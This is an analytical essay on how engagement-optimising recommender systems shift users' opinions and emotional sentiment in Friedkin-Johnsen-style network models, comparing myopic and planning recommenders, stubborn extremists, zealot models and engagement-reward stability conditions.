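This shift depends on Carla and Dan receiving the same item. A recommender that could send each of them the best match would send Carla 0.2 and Dan 0.8, and neither would move. Sprenger and colleagues give a television channel as an example of a shared feed. They argue that social media is another, because platforms can't model every user separately and instead pool people with similar preferences and demographics.

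The usual ranking procedure, as De Pasquale and colleagues describe it, scores posts for each user separately, so two users with similar demographics can get quite different feeds. A shared recommendation describes this poorly. The model in *Network-aware Recommender System via Online Feedback Optimization* (Chandrasekaran, De Pasquale and colleagues, 2024) gives each user a separate recommendation and lets the recommender observe only clicks, which is closer to how platforms work.

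### The planning recommender favours users who are hard to move

A recommender that plans ahead can reduce the differences between users, whereas a myopic one takes them as given. One shared item suits similar users better, so less engagement is lost.

Sprenger and colleagues' planning recommender first calculates the best combination of item and user states that could persist indefinitely. Then, at each step, it plans a sequence of items (50 in their simulations) that ends at those states, shows the first item, and plans again from the users' new states. Engineers call this model predictive control. *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) also calculates the best long-run states first, for users who hold opinions on several topics.

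The method requires the exact weights between users and each user's exact stubbornness. Sprenger and colleagues say no platform could have this information, and use the planning recommender as a benchmark for the myopic one.

Its long-run item is also an average of the users' states, but a weighted one. Let cᵢ be the amount by which user i's long-run state rises if the item rises permanently by 1. Setting the derivative of the long-run cost to zero gives

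$$u^* = \frac{\sum_i (1-c_i)\,x_i^*}{\sum_i (1-c_i)}$$

The planning recommender gives the most weight to the users whom the feed moves least. Carla's c is 0.82 and Dan's is 0.33, so Dan counts almost four times as much. The recommender moves the feed close to Dan because Carla will follow it.

| Feed | Long-run item | Carla | Dan | Average | Engagement cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 | – |
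| Myopic | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.015 |
| Planning | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.011 |
| Always at 1 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.039 |
| Always at 0 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.286 |

Planning cuts the cost by about a quarter and raises the average by another 0.05. If Dan were calm and Carla extreme, planning would lower the average.

The two recommenders lead to the same long-run states if, in the state where the myopic one settles, the users who are hard to move have the same average opinion as everyone else. The simplest case, which Sprenger and colleagues point out, is when all users start with the same opinion.

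### Why nobody ends outside the starting range

Sprenger and colleagues prove that under either recommender, every user's long-run state lies between the lowest and highest starting states in the network. The ordinary Friedkin-Johnsen model has the same property, which *Gossips and Prejudices* (2013) also derives. Adding a recommender brings in content from outside the group but preserves this property, because both recommenders end up showing an average of the users' own states.

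The reasoning is easiest to follow for the user with the highest long-run state. Suppose this user settled above everyone's starting state. Their long-run state would be a weighted average of other users' states, the item and their own starting state. No other user's state could be higher than theirs, nor could the item, and their starting state would be lower. If they were stubborn, and so gave some weight to their starting state, the average would be lower than their long-run state, a contradiction. A user with no stubbornness could avoid this only if everyone they listened to had the same long-run state, but following those links eventually leads to a stubborn user, to whom the same contradiction applies.

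The limit holds at every step for a myopic recommender, but the proof for a planning recommender covers only the long run, so it doesn't rule out temporary violations of the limit before then.

This restricts what "drift to extremes" can mean here. The average can rise, as it did for Carla and Dan, and individual users can end far from where they started. But no user can become more extreme than the most extreme user was at the start, and the gap between the highest and lowest users can't end up wider.

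The limit comes from the recommender's objective; the equation for users' states would let them move further. A feed held at 1 takes both Carla and Dan above 0.8, the top of their starting range. To show how far a propagandist could move a network, Sprenger and colleagues calculate the lowest and highest long-run states a recommender could impose on each user. For Carla these are 0.04 and 0.85. With confirmation bias as the only source of engagement, content that far from users' states loses engagement, so continuing to show it does not serve the objective of an engagement-only recommender.

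### Twenty users, with and without a feed

To find out how much the feed changes opinions, Sprenger and colleagues simulated 1,000 networks of 20 users with random starting opinions and random influence weights. They divided the networks equally among four densities: 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the possible links between users. Each simulation ran for 50 steps, by which time opinions had settled. They then ran the same networks without a recommender and calculated the difference between each user's two final opinions, as a percentage of the one formed without the feed.

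In the sparsest networks the average shift was 0.5%. The largest average shift was 91.6% with the myopic recommender and 92.5% with the planning one. Sprenger and colleagues take the large shifts as evidence of a "profound effect" on individual opinions, and note that the recommender can produce it without planning ahead.

Shifts as large as 92% must have been rare. The sparsest group had 250 networks, with 5,000 users in total. If the mean shift was 0.5%, at most about 27 users could have shifted by 92%, even if no other user shifted.

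The percentages also exaggerate changes at the low end of the scale. By this measure, the myopic feed shifts Carla by 193% (from 0.20 to 0.59) and Dan by 5%. A 92% fall would bring a user almost to 0, which is hard to do with a feed that shows the average of 20 random opinions. The largest shifts were therefore probably rises by users who would otherwise have stayed near 0. Such a rise is a move toward the middle on an opinion scale, but on a sentiment scale it would mean a calm person becoming more upset.

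Denser networks had much smaller shifts. In a dense network, users already hear from most of the others, so they learn little from a feed that shows the average. Carla and Dan, by contrast, are connected only through the feed. Sprenger and colleagues point out that real online networks tend to be dense locally and sparse overall, so the sparse simulations may be more relevant.

The planning recommender achieved more engagement than the myopic one in all 1,000 networks, but only marginally, and it caused only slightly larger shifts. Sprenger and colleagues give one exception, a six-user network with a stubborn extremist, where planning made a large difference. They expect that with realistic, imperfect knowledge of the network, the planning recommender would do worse than the myopic one.

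### The same equation with sentiment

In the sentiment version by Pagan and colleagues, u is the emotional intensity of the recommended item, and the engagement cost stays the same. *Misinformation Mitigation over Social Networks*, their June 2026 conference paper, is mainly about penalising emotional content to reduce misinformation. The engagement-only run is the baseline against which they compare the penalty.

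The larger of the two networks has 100 users and 25% of the possible links between them. The recommender reaches 80% of users directly. Stubbornness, the weight a user keeps on their starting state, ranges from 0 to 0.05. The simulation runs for 100 steps.

The users' starting states come from a Beta(7,2) distribution, a bell-like curve between 0 and 1 that peaks near the top. The mean is 7/9, or about 0.78, and about 96% of users start above 0.5. In a typical draw of 100 users, starting states range from roughly 0.4 to 0.98. Pagan and colleagues say this reflects populations in which "mildly negative content dominates engagement", but a mean of 0.78 is not very mild on a scale where 1 means highly emotional.

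They ran the simulation in two ways. In one, the recommender could show an item at any value from 0 to 1. In the other, it had to choose from real statements that a language model had scored for emotional intensity. They report that engagement-only ranking moved average sentiment toward more negative values both times, which they call a "negative drift". The drift could come from the equations, the starting values or the available content.

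### Looking for the source of the drift

The equations treat anger and calm symmetrically. Replacing every state x with 1 − x and every item u with 1 − u leaves the update rule and the engagement cost unchanged. Starting values from the mirror-image distribution, with a mean of 0.22, would therefore produce the same curves upside down. Any tendency to rise would become an equally strong tendency to fall in the mirrored network, so it would have to come from the users' starting values and their influence on one another.

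*The Impact of External Sources on the Friedkin-Johnsen Model* (Out, Tu and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of the model in which any two connected people influence each other with equal weight and everyone gives their own starting opinion the same fixed weight. In this version, the sum of all opinions is the same at the end as at the start, so averaging can't change the mean.

Pagan and colleagues' network is less symmetrical, so its average can move, as Carla and Dan's did. But it would rise much only if the angrier users were more stubborn or more influential, and nothing in the described set-up makes them so. If stubbornness is spread evenly between 0 and 0.05 and is unrelated to starting sentiment, and users are about equally influential, chance differences would typically change the average by about 0.01, with a fall as likely as a rise.

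Pagan and colleagues describe the table of influence weights as "row-substochastic", which allows a user's weights to add up to less than 1. Missing weight has the same effect as listening to an extra user who is always at 0. This could introduce a direction, but it would move users toward calmer sentiment rather than toward extremes.

The starting values explain more. The population starts at 0.78, and the myopic recommender shows it content at 0.78, so average sentiment stays high. In the other runs, a penalty pulls users toward calmer content, so the engagement-only curve ends well above the others even if it has hardly moved. Some of the reported drift may be this difference between runs rather than a change within one.

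The shape of the starting distribution could also give an impression of drift. With so little stubbornness, nearly everyone should end close to the common average of 0.78. About 44% of users start below that average and would become more negative, while the other 56% would become calmer. Users who start out calm would move further. For example, someone at 0.4 would rise by almost 0.4, while someone at 0.98 would fall by only 0.2. The typical user would shift up or down by about 0.11, but the average would not change.

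The available content can't easily explain a rise either. When the recommender can show any value, it matches the users' average exactly, so it introduces no shift. In the runs with real statements, the false ones have an average intensity of 0.54 and the true ones 0.38, both well below the users' starting average of 0.78. If the recommender can't find a statement near 0.78, the best available match is more likely to be too calm than too emotional, because most of the pool is calmer than the users.

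A feed chosen at random from the pool would average about 0.46 and would probably calm these users considerably, because they have little attachment to their starting states. Engagement-only ranking instead selects the statements that match users most closely, near 0.78, and keeps users about as negative as they started. The feed is therefore much more emotional than the pool, and users end up more negative than they would with a random feed.

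Pagan and colleagues' measurements fit this account. In the 100-user runs with real statements, they measured how far each user's final state was from the starting one, in either direction. This distance was smallest under engagement-only ranking and grew as they strengthened the penalty. They attribute the growth to stronger moderation of users' initially extreme emotions.

The paper doesn't show a run without any recommender, which would separate the feed's effect from ordinary averaging between users. The three configurations it lists are a myopic recommender without the penalty, a myopic one with it, and a planning one with it. Sprenger and colleagues' simulations offer a rough substitute. At the same 25% density of links, their recommenders shifted the average user by 0.5%, or 0.004 for a user at 0.78. The feed should matter even less in the larger network, where each user hears from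 about 25 others instead of about five.

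## Theory: how a stubborn extremist moves other users

The 100-user simulation has no obvious source of upward drift, but a stubborn extremist would provide one. The extremist can have this effect even with no friends in the network, as long as the recommender counts them as part of the audience.

### Five users and an extremist they ignore

Suppose five ordinary users start at a sentiment intensity of 0.3 and have a stubbornness of 0.05. They give 30% of their remaining attention to the feed and 70% to one another. A sixth user is a stubborn extremist with an intensity of 1, whom the other five ignore. The recommender is myopic and shows everyone the same item, whose intensity under confirmation bias is the average of all six users' intensities.

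The first item is at (5 × 0.3 + 1)/6, or about 0.42. The five ordinary users are identical, so they share one state, x. If the item is at u, their next state is

0.95 × (0.7x + 0.3u) + 0.05 × 0.3

They reach 0.33 after one step, 0.52 after ten and 0.60 after twenty. In the long run x stops changing, and putting u = (5x + 1)/6 into the rule gives x = 0.0625/0.0975, or about 0.64. The feed settles at 0.70. Without the extremist, the average would have started at 0.3 and nobody would have moved.

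Here the feed has the same effect as a direct tie to the extremist. One sixth of each item's position comes from the extremist, so a user who gives the feed a weight of 0.3 gives the extremist a weight of 0.3/6 = 0.05. The other 0.25 goes back to the ordinary users. If the platform removed the feed and each of the five ordinary users gave the extremist 5% of their social attention instead, they would end up at the same positions.

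The tie pulls each user toward 1 with a weight of 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, and stubbornness pulls them back toward 0.3 with a weight of 0.05. These weights are almost equal, so the five users settle almost halfway between 0.3 and 1. With a stubbornness of 0.5, the weights would be 0.025 and 0.5, and the five would settle at 0.33.

For any group of identical ordinary users, the long-run state is

$$x^* = \frac{\lambda\, x(0) + (1-\lambda)\, g s}{\lambda + (1-\lambda)\, g s}$$

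where λ is their stubbornness, g is the weight they give the feed, and s is the extremists' share of the average that the feed shows.

### One extremist among a hundred users

If the same extremist shares a feed with 99 ordinary users, s falls from 1/6 to 1/100, the tie falls from 0.05 to 0.003, and the 99 users settle at about 0.34. The extremist more than doubles the sentiment of five users but hardly changes that of 99, so small demonstration networks exaggerate how much one such user can move others on a platform.

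How far the other users move depends on the extremists' share of the feed, which can be larger than their share of the users. A recommender that learns from clicks and comments has more data on people who click and comment more. If the extremist's activity gave them ten times the weight of an ordinary user, s would be 10/109 and the other 99 users would settle at 0.54.

The extremist's influence also depends on how the recommender measures a bad match. Squaring the distances makes one very dissatisfied user count heavily. A myopic recommender that minimised the total unsquared distance would show the median user's state, 0.3, and the extremist would have no effect on anyone.

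### Why planning favours the extremist

A planning recommender moves the five ordinary users to about 0.84, with the feed at 0.93. As in Carla and Dan's case, it gives more weight to users whom the feed moves less. Permanently raising the item by 1 would raise an ordinary user's long-run state by 0.85, so each of the five has a weight of 1 − 0.85 = 0.15. The extremist wouldn't move at all, so their weight is 1, more than the other five users' combined weight of 0.75.

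Under the myopic feed, the extremist accounts for 0.089 of the total engagement cost of 0.107. Planning cuts the extremist's part to 0.005 by moving the feed close to 1. The other five users move toward the feed, so their part rises only from 0.018 to 0.044, and the total falls by 54%.

The table gives the long-run state of ordinary users who start at 0.3, with one extremist in the audience.

| Ordinary users | Their stubbornness | Myopic feed | Planning feed |
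|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| 99 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| 99 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Dilution protects users much less from a planning recommender. With 99 ordinary users at a stubbornness of 0.01, the myopic feed moves them to 0.46 and the planning feed to 0.91. If they are fairly stubborn, neither recommender moves them much, because a planning recommender gains little from pushing users who hardly move.

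### The two published networks

Sprenger and colleagues simulated a similar case on an opinion scale. Five users with little stubbornness (0.001 to 0.092) start with opinions between 0.59 and 0.83, and a sixth stays at 0. None of the five listens to the sixth, because Sprenger and colleagues assume that moderate people discount someone they recognise as an extremist.

Both recommenders moved the five other users toward the extremist. The planning recommender's long-run engagement cost was 57% lower than the myopic one's, and it shifted opinions 24.9% more on average. Sprenger and colleagues explain that when everyone gets the same item, the best long-run strategy is to bring the other users closer to the one who won't move.

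Pagan and colleagues inverted this network for their sentiment model. The five ordinary users start with sentiment values between 0.17 and 0.41, and the extremist stays at 1. Without a penalty on emotional content, the myopic recommender raised average sentiment over the 50 steps. They did not run a planning recommender without the penalty.

The model gives a clear reason for the rise here, unlike in the 100-user network. The first item is at about 0.42, just above the highest of the five ordinary users, so the feed pulls all five upward. With a stubbornness of 0.025, the middle of the range Pagan and colleagues list, and the same weights as in the worked example, they would settle at about 0.76.

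The rise mirrors the fall in the original network because the equations are symmetric. If we read that network as a sentiment model, one permanently calm user calms five agitated ones. Similarly, in the worked example, adding a stubbornly calm user at 0 to the six-person audience lowers the five ordinary users' long-run state from 0.64 to 0.42.

### When ordinary users have no anchor

An older line of research leaves out ordinary people's attachment to their starting views, so stubborn people, whom physicists call zealots, have far more influence in its models. Much of this research uses the voter model, in which everyone holds one of two opinions and repeatedly copies a randomly chosen neighbour.

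Mobilia's *Does a single zealot affect an infinite group of voters?* models one zealot on an infinite grid of people. Neighbours can change the zealot's mind, but it keeps returning to the opinion it favours. On a line or a flat grid, everyone eventually agrees with the zealot, though on the flat grid this happens extremely slowly. On a three-dimensional grid, the zealot's influence fades with distance and never reaches everyone. This is because tracing an opinion back through the people who copied it always leads to the zealot in one or two dimensions, but may never do so in three.

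*On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model* (Mobilia, Petersen and Redner, 2007) studies a population where anyone can copy anyone else's opinion, but zealots never change theirs. On average, the population ends up divided in the same proportions as its zealots. Among 1,000 voters, 120 zealots on one side and 60 on the other produce an average split of two to one, whatever opinions the other 820 started with. When both sides have equal numbers of zealots, how far opinion fluctuates around an even split depends on the number of zealots, not on the size of the population. A few zealots can therefore prevent a lasting consensus in a very large group.

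One extremist among 100 had little effect in the dilution result because the ordinary users were attached to their starting states. If the 99 ordinary users in the worked example had no stubbornness, they would all end up at 1, though they would take about 230 steps to cover half the distance, compared with about 14 for the group of five. The extremist's share would then affect only how fast people move, as in the equations of Mobilia and colleagues. If ordinary users have even a little attachment to their starting states, the share also affects where they stop.

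Ordinary users' stubbornness limits an extremist's long-run influence only if it keeps pulling them back to their starting opinions. In *Optimizing Opinions with Stubborn Agents Under Time-Varying Dynamics* (Hunter and Zaman, 2018), ordinary users instead give each new post less weight as time passes, so they become attached to their current opinion, which may already differ from their starting one. Hunter and Zaman prove that this does not change where opinions settle on average, provided the weights don't shrink too fast. For example, the stubborn users still determine the average final opinion of a user who gives the hundredth post a weight of about 1/100.

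One of the main uncertainties in the prediction for emotion is whether people's baseline mood stays fixed. If people return to a calm baseline every day, it would act like the Friedkin-Johnsen anchor, and a single extremist in a large audience would have little effect. If the baseline adjusts to what people see, the same extremist could eventually move them much further.

### Stubborn people who disagree

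With stubborn people on both sides, ordinary people may never settle on an opinion. *Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks* (Acemoglu, Como and colleagues, 2010) models people who meet in random pairs, with each ordinary person moving part of the way toward the opinion they hear. If all the stubborn people who can influence an ordinary person, directly or through others, hold the same view, that person converges on it. If those stubborn people hold different views, the person's opinion fluctuates forever.

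The simplest case has one ordinary person between two stubborn ones, whose opinions stay fixed at 0 and 1. At each meeting, the ordinary person is equally likely to see either one and moves halfway toward that person's opinion. The ordinary person's opinion averages 0.5 over time, but in the long run it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

The Friedkin-Johnsen model has no such fluctuations because everyone averages all their influences at every step. Random encounters describe scrolling through posts better. A user whose feed mixes stubbornly calm and stubbornly hostile accounts could therefore be near 0.9 one evening and near 0.1 the next without any drift, and researchers who measured them only twice could mistake the fluctuation for a trend.

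### Position in the network

In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, an ordinary person's long-run average opinion is a weighted average of the stubborn people's views. The weight on each stubborn person's view is the probability that a random walk starting from the ordinary person reaches that stubborn person before any other. At each step, the walk moves to a random contact of the current person, with stronger ties more likely. Stubborn people therefore have more influence when they are close to many others or on the routes between them.

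Two of their examples show how large the effect can be. In a star network, everyone else is connected only to the person at the centre. If that person is stubborn, the others adopt their view, and a second stubborn person at the edge has no influence on them. If both stubborn people are at the edge, everyone else's view averages halfway between theirs.

The other example joins two tight-knit groups of equal size by a single link. Each group has one stubborn person, whose opinion is fixed at 0 in the first group and 1 in the second. With 12 people, most ordinary members average 0.1 in the first group and 0.9 in the second, and these averages approach 0 and 1 as the groups grow. In a large network where influence mixes quickly, the same two stubborn people would have roughly equal effects on most of the network, because ordinary people would influence one another many times before a stubborn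 person's view reached them.

A shared feed changes these positions. In the six-user example, the extremist has no followers and would have no influence without the recommender. The recommender shows every user the audience average, which gives the extremist the same tie to each of them. Friends can also pass this influence on, as Mollabagher and Naghizadeh point out. Suppose only one of the five ordinary users reads the feed, and the attention they give one another is spread evenly across the five, themselves included. The reader ends at 0.43, and the other four still rise from 0.30 to 0.41.

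Hunter and Zaman tested how much a stubborn account's position in the network matters, using two real Twitter follower networks, one of about 105,000 users who discussed Brexit and one of about 40,000 who discussed the Gilets Jaunes protests in France. To each they added one simulated account with its opinion fixed at 1 that posted as often as the average ordinary user, and they used their model to calculate the effect of giving it different followers.

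In the model, choosing 100 followers one at a time, each for the greatest gain, moved the opinions of 1,197 ordinary Brexit users and 403 ordinary Gilets Jaunes users above 0.5. This is about twelve and four users per follower, but only about 1.5% and 1% of ordinary users. Choosing the users with the most followers was less effective, and choosing the most frequent posters was the least effective. The follower links and posting rates are real, but the model calculates the changes in opinion, so the results don't show how many people one account would persuade in practice.

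In some models, the extremist's position in the network doesn't matter. *Opinion Dynamics with Memory Loss and Communication Delays* (2026) derives a threshold for how strongly a single bot must push its opinion to shift a network, and this threshold doesn't depend on the network's shape. The Friedkin-Johnsen model has no such threshold, so even a very weak tie moves people a little.

### Confident extremists and unsure moderates

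All these models assume that some people are stubborn. Deffuant, Amblard and colleagues (2002), in *How can extremism prevail?*, explained stubbornness by confidence instead. In their model, each person has an opinion between −1 and +1 and an uncertainty, which sets the range of opinions they find plausible. When two people meet, the more certain one has more influence. Both their opinions and their uncertainties can change, but people whose ranges overlap too little have no effect on each other.

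Suppose a moderate at 0 with an uncertainty of 1.4 meets an extremist at 1 with an uncertainty of 0.1. The moderate's range, −1.4 to 1.4, contains the extremist's range, 0.9 to 1.1. At the speed used in the paper's main examples, the moderate moves to 0.5 and their uncertainty falls to 0.75. The extremist doesn't change, because the moderate is too unsure to influence them. If the moderate's uncertainty had been 0.4, the two ranges would not have overlapped and neither person would have moved.

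Deffuant and colleagues simulated 200 people with equal numbers of extremists at each end. They found three outcomes:

- When moderates were fairly sure of themselves (uncertainty 0.4), only 4% of them became extreme, even though extremists made up 20% of the population.
- At an uncertainty of 1.2, with 25% extremists, nearly all the moderates became extreme, with 43% going to the positive end and 56% to the negative end.
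- At 1.4, with only 10% extremists, 98% of moderates went to the same extreme.

The third outcome was unstable. In another run with the same settings, only one moderate became extreme and the rest stayed near the centre. Chance differences in starting opinions determined whether the population moved to an extreme, and to which one.

The exact figures may not be reliable, because a later team wrote two independent versions of the model that agreed with each other but differed considerably from the published results. But *Modelling Group Opinion Shift to Extreme* reports the same move to a single extreme in a variant with smoother influence, using 100 very unsure moderates and five extremists at each end.

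This account differs from the worked example in how distance affects influence. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, the extremist's pull grows with distance, so an extremist at 1 pulls harder on a person at 0 than on a person at 0.8. In the model of Deffuant and colleagues, the extremist may have no direct influence on people whose opinions are far away. A shared feed could still move them. Moderates at 0.3 might dismiss the extremist's own posts, but the first item they see is at 0.42, and later items become more extreme only as the moderates do.

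Neither account explains where the first extremists come from. *From anti-conformism to extremism* (2015) makes this criticism of Deffuant and colleagues' model, and it applies equally to the six-user networks, which start with an extremist in place.

### Are real extremists fixed?

Hunter and Zaman trained a neural network to score tweets from 0 to 1 and treated Twitter users with an average score below 0.1 or above 0.9 as stubborn, meaning their opinions never change. This rule classified about 23% of the Brexit users and 5% of the Gilets Jaunes users as stubborn. They justify it by citing research in which most people kept their opinion when they were more confident than their partner, and by arguing that people with extreme opinions are usually confident.

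That is a reasonable assumption for political convictions, but it is not a measurement of stubbornness. An account can also score 0.95 for months because the accounts around it do, and its score might change if theirs did.

A person who is always furious is also less plausible than one whose conviction never changes. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that stubborn agents might represent leaders, political parties or media sources. This interpretation also suits sentiment better, because an organisation or automated account can publish hostile posts every day without anyone behind it feeling angry.

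In the worked example, the extremist has to be much more stubborn than the other users but doesn't have to be completely fixed. Suppose the extremist starts at 1 and gives the feed a weight of one minus their stubbornness. With a stubbornness of 0.9, the five ordinary users still reach 0.63, compared with 0.64 for a fixed extremist. At 0.5, they reach 0.54. If the extremist were as stubborn as everyone else, at 0.05, the five users would reach only 0.34.

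The extremist also has to stay on the platform for the shift to last. If the extremist left after the five users had reached 0.64, the feed would show only the average of those five, and their attachment to 0.3 would bring them halfway back to it in about 14 steps.

### Would everyone see the same feed?

The extremist affects the others only because the recommender chooses the same item for all six users. Pooling users by preference, which Sprenger and colleagues cite in defence of a shared feed, would tend to separate the extremist from the five moderates. The moderates would then get items at 0.3 and stay there, while the extremist would get items at 1. A feed shared by the extremist and the moderates is more realistic if platforms group people by location, age or interests unrelated to tone, so that a hostile football fan and five calm ones get the same posts.

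The extremist in these networks influences others only as a member of the audience. The recommender moves the feed upward to suit the extremist's taste, but never shows anyone the extremist's own posts. Public concern is mostly about hostile users whose posts reach many others. That could happen even with fully personalised feeds, but only if calm users engaged with posts much angrier than they are. Under confirmation bias they would not, so a model of hostile posters needs a different engagement function.

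## Theory: the assumptions that push users beyond their starting range

Averaging alone cannot take users past the starting range, even if a feed shows them their own average. *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization* (Dandekar, Goel and Lee, 2012) proves a related limit. If ties are equally strong in both directions, repeated averaging never increases total disagreement, however strongly people prefer similar friends. Total disagreement here is the sum of the squared differences between friends, each weighted by the strength of their tie.

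Models in which users leave the starting range therefore include at least one assumption beyond averaging. The added assumption may be that content exists only at the extremes, that engagement rises with extremity, that users respond non-linearly to what they see, or that they move away from views they dislike. Many models combine several of these assumptions, which makes it hard to tell which one produces the result.

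### Content that exists only at the extremes

In Rossi and colleagues' model, every article is fully for or fully against, so the recommender has no mild articles to show a reader with mild views. To isolate the effect of this assumption, suppose a user's position lies on a scale from 0 to 1. The user has a stubbornness of 0.05 and divides their remaining attention between a personal feed (30%) and their own current state (70%). The recommender always shows the available item closest to the user.

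| Items available | User who starts at 0.3 | User who starts at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | ends at 0.04 | ends at 0.94 |
| 0, 0.5 and 1 | ends at 0.47 | ends at 0.51 |
| 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 | stays at 0.30 | stays at 0.60 |

With two items, both users leave the range they started in. Adding a third item in the middle brings them together instead. If items are evenly spaced, the closest one is never further away from a user than half the gap between neighbouring items, so no user can move more than that. This limit is 0.5 with two items, 0.25 with three and 0.05 with eleven.

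In *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, Davidson and Ye (2025) used a fuller model to vary the number of positions content could take. They simulated 500 users with personal feeds for 1,000 steps and repeated each setting 50 times. Opinions ranged from −1 to +1, and users gave a weight of only 0.1 to their starting opinions. With content only at −1 and +1, likes and watch time both exceeded 90% of the maximum, and users moved strongly toward the two ends. With three to nine positions, polarisation fell below its starting level. It fell most when the number of positions was odd, because one item was then exactly neutral and usually went viral.

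Davidson and Ye's finding that opinion barely moves with eleven or more positions depends on how strictly the recommender favours its highest-scoring items. They obtained it with a fairly exploratory recommender. When they made the recommender much stricter in separate simulations with 21 positions, the opinions of users who had started mostly near neutral became about 34% more spread out, and the average squared opinion, a measure of extremity, rose by about 69%.

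The model's engagement rules may explain this. A user likes a video 0.5 away from their own opinion about 97% of the time, so a strict recommender can settle on a video some distance from the user's opinion. Users also watch more of a video that is more extreme than their own opinion. For example, a user at 0.5 watches about 78% of a video at 0.5 but 92% of one at 1. A wide choice of content therefore keeps users in place only if the recommender reliably picks the closest match.

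Viral content had the opposite effect. This model's recommender combines each user's history with an item's recent popularity among all users. With eleven positions, polarisation rose when popularity had less than half the weight and fell substantially when it had more. Davidson and Ye explain that the viral item was nearly always neutral or close to it, so everyone moved toward the middle.

This probably wouldn't carry over to sentiment. The viral item was neutral because the users' opinions were balanced around neutral. In a population that starts at a sentiment of 0.78, the item that suits most people would be angry, and making it viral would bring calm users up to its level. Except when there are just two positions, the model also allows only one item to go viral at a time, so two hostile camps can't each have their own viral item.

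### Engagement that rises with extremity

Sprenger and colleagues, and Pagan and colleagues after them, measure engagement by the squared distance between user and item. Other models multiply the two positions. Expanding the square shows how the two forms are related:

$$-(x-u)^2 = 2xu - x^2 - u^2$$

The first term on the right is the product form, apart from a factor of 2. The other two terms penalize extremity, one for the user and one for the item, so the distance form discourages extreme content without an explicit rule against it.

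Removing the penalties changes what a myopic recommender shows. For a user at 0.3, the distance form is highest when the item is also at 0.3, while the product form, 0.3u, keeps rising with u. A recommender that uses the product form therefore always chooses the most extreme item available, even when moderate content is plentiful.

The kind of drift depends on the scale. On an opinion scale from −1 to +1, the product is highest at +1 for users above zero and at −1 for users below it, so personal feeds polarise the population. On a sentiment scale from 0 to 1, every user who isn't perfectly calm gets an item at 1. Carla and Dan, the two users who share a feed, would have their feed held at 1, which would take both above their starting range. This upward drift doesn't require a stubborn extremist or depend on which user is more stubborn.

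Taken literally, the product is a strange description of emotion, because a perfectly calm user would never react to anything. Negativity bias can be added more gently by keeping the distance form and giving each item a small bonus proportional to its intensity:

$$-(x-u)^2 + \kappa u$$

The best item for a user at x is then at x + κ/2. If κ is 0.2, the feed stays 0.1 ahead of the user. Without the extremist, the five ordinary users from the extremist example, who start at 0.3, would end at 0.87. Each time they move up, the feed moves up too, and only their weak attachment to 0.3 holds them back. With a stubbornness of 0.5 instead of 0.05, they would stop at 0.33.

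A small negativity bias can thus have about as large an effect as the full product form, but only on users whose baseline mood is weakly anchored. The effect depends more on the size of the bias and the strength of the anchor than on the exact formula.

Engagement can also rise with how extreme the users are, not only with how extreme the items are. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2025) models people who click a news article and can then "highlight" it, which stands for liking or sharing. In the paper's data from human participants, those with more extreme views highlighted more often. A ranking that rewards highlights therefore gives their tastes more weight than their numbers alone would.

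For example, suppose eight moderates highlight 10% of the articles they click and two extreme users highlight 30%. If everyone clicks equally often, the extreme users supply 20% of the clicks. If each click earns an article one popularity point and each highlight adds 100 more, the largest reward in the simulations, the extreme users supply about 41% of the points.

When the platform also gives left, centre and right users separate rankings, moderates on each side see what the more extreme people on their own side have promoted. In D'Ignazi and colleagues' model, users then clicked more extreme and more polarised news across a wide range of settings. Users' views stay fixed in the model, so it predicts a change in what people read, not in what they think or feel.

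### When an engagement reward makes the system unstable

Under the product form, a recommender that plans ahead has a further reason to favour extremity, because a more extreme user can produce more engagement later. Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, asked how large the engagement reward can be before the best long-run policy may stop being safe. They describe their product reward as consistent with Sprenger and colleagues' engagement measure, but the two share only the product term.

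In their model, opinions and recommendations can take any value, with 0 as neutral. The platform minimises a cost that adds up over an unlimited time. Engagement reduces the cost. The cost rises with polarisation (distance from neutral), with distance from the opinion the user would hold without the recommender's steering, which they call the baseline, and with effort, meaning the strength of the recommendation. For one user whose baseline is neutral, the cost at each moment is

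$$q x^2 - e\,xu + r u^2$$

where e is the engagement weight, r is the effort weight, and q is the sum of the baseline and polarisation weights. Completing the square gives

$$r\left(u - \frac{e}{2r}x\right)^2 + \left(q - \frac{e^2}{4r}\right)x^2$$

The first part is never negative, and the platform can make it zero by choosing the right item. The second part depends only on the user. If its coefficient is positive, an extreme user always costs the platform something, whatever it shows. This gives the condition

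$$q > \frac{e^2}{4r}$$

When the condition holds, the best policy is stable. Mariano and Frasca give a stricter version for a whole network, which uses the smallest baseline, polarisation and effort weights and the largest engagement weight among its users.

The distance form corresponds to q = 1, e = 2 and r = 1. Both sides of the condition then equal 1, so the form lies on the boundary. Its built-in penalties are just large enough to cancel the reward for extremity, and any additional weight on polarisation or the baseline satisfies the condition.

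Suppose the engagement weight is 2, the effort weight is 1, and the baseline and polarisation weights add up to 0.75. The condition fails because that sum must exceed 1. The outcome also depends on how strongly the user is anchored. In the model, a user with an anchoring weight of 1 changes at the rate u − 2x. To hold this user at x permanently, the feed must show content at 2x, which may take more effort than the engagement it generates is worth. The table gives the model's results for different engagement weights.

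| Engagement weight | Condition holds? | Best policy | User's distance from neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Yes | Show content at 0.68 times the user's opinion | Halves every 0.52 time units |
| 2.0 | No | Show content at 1.13 times the user's opinion | Halves every 0.80 time units |
| 2.3 | No | Show content at 1.61 times the user's opinion | Halves every 1.79 time units |
| 3.0 | No | None exists, because pushing further always pays | Can grow without limit |

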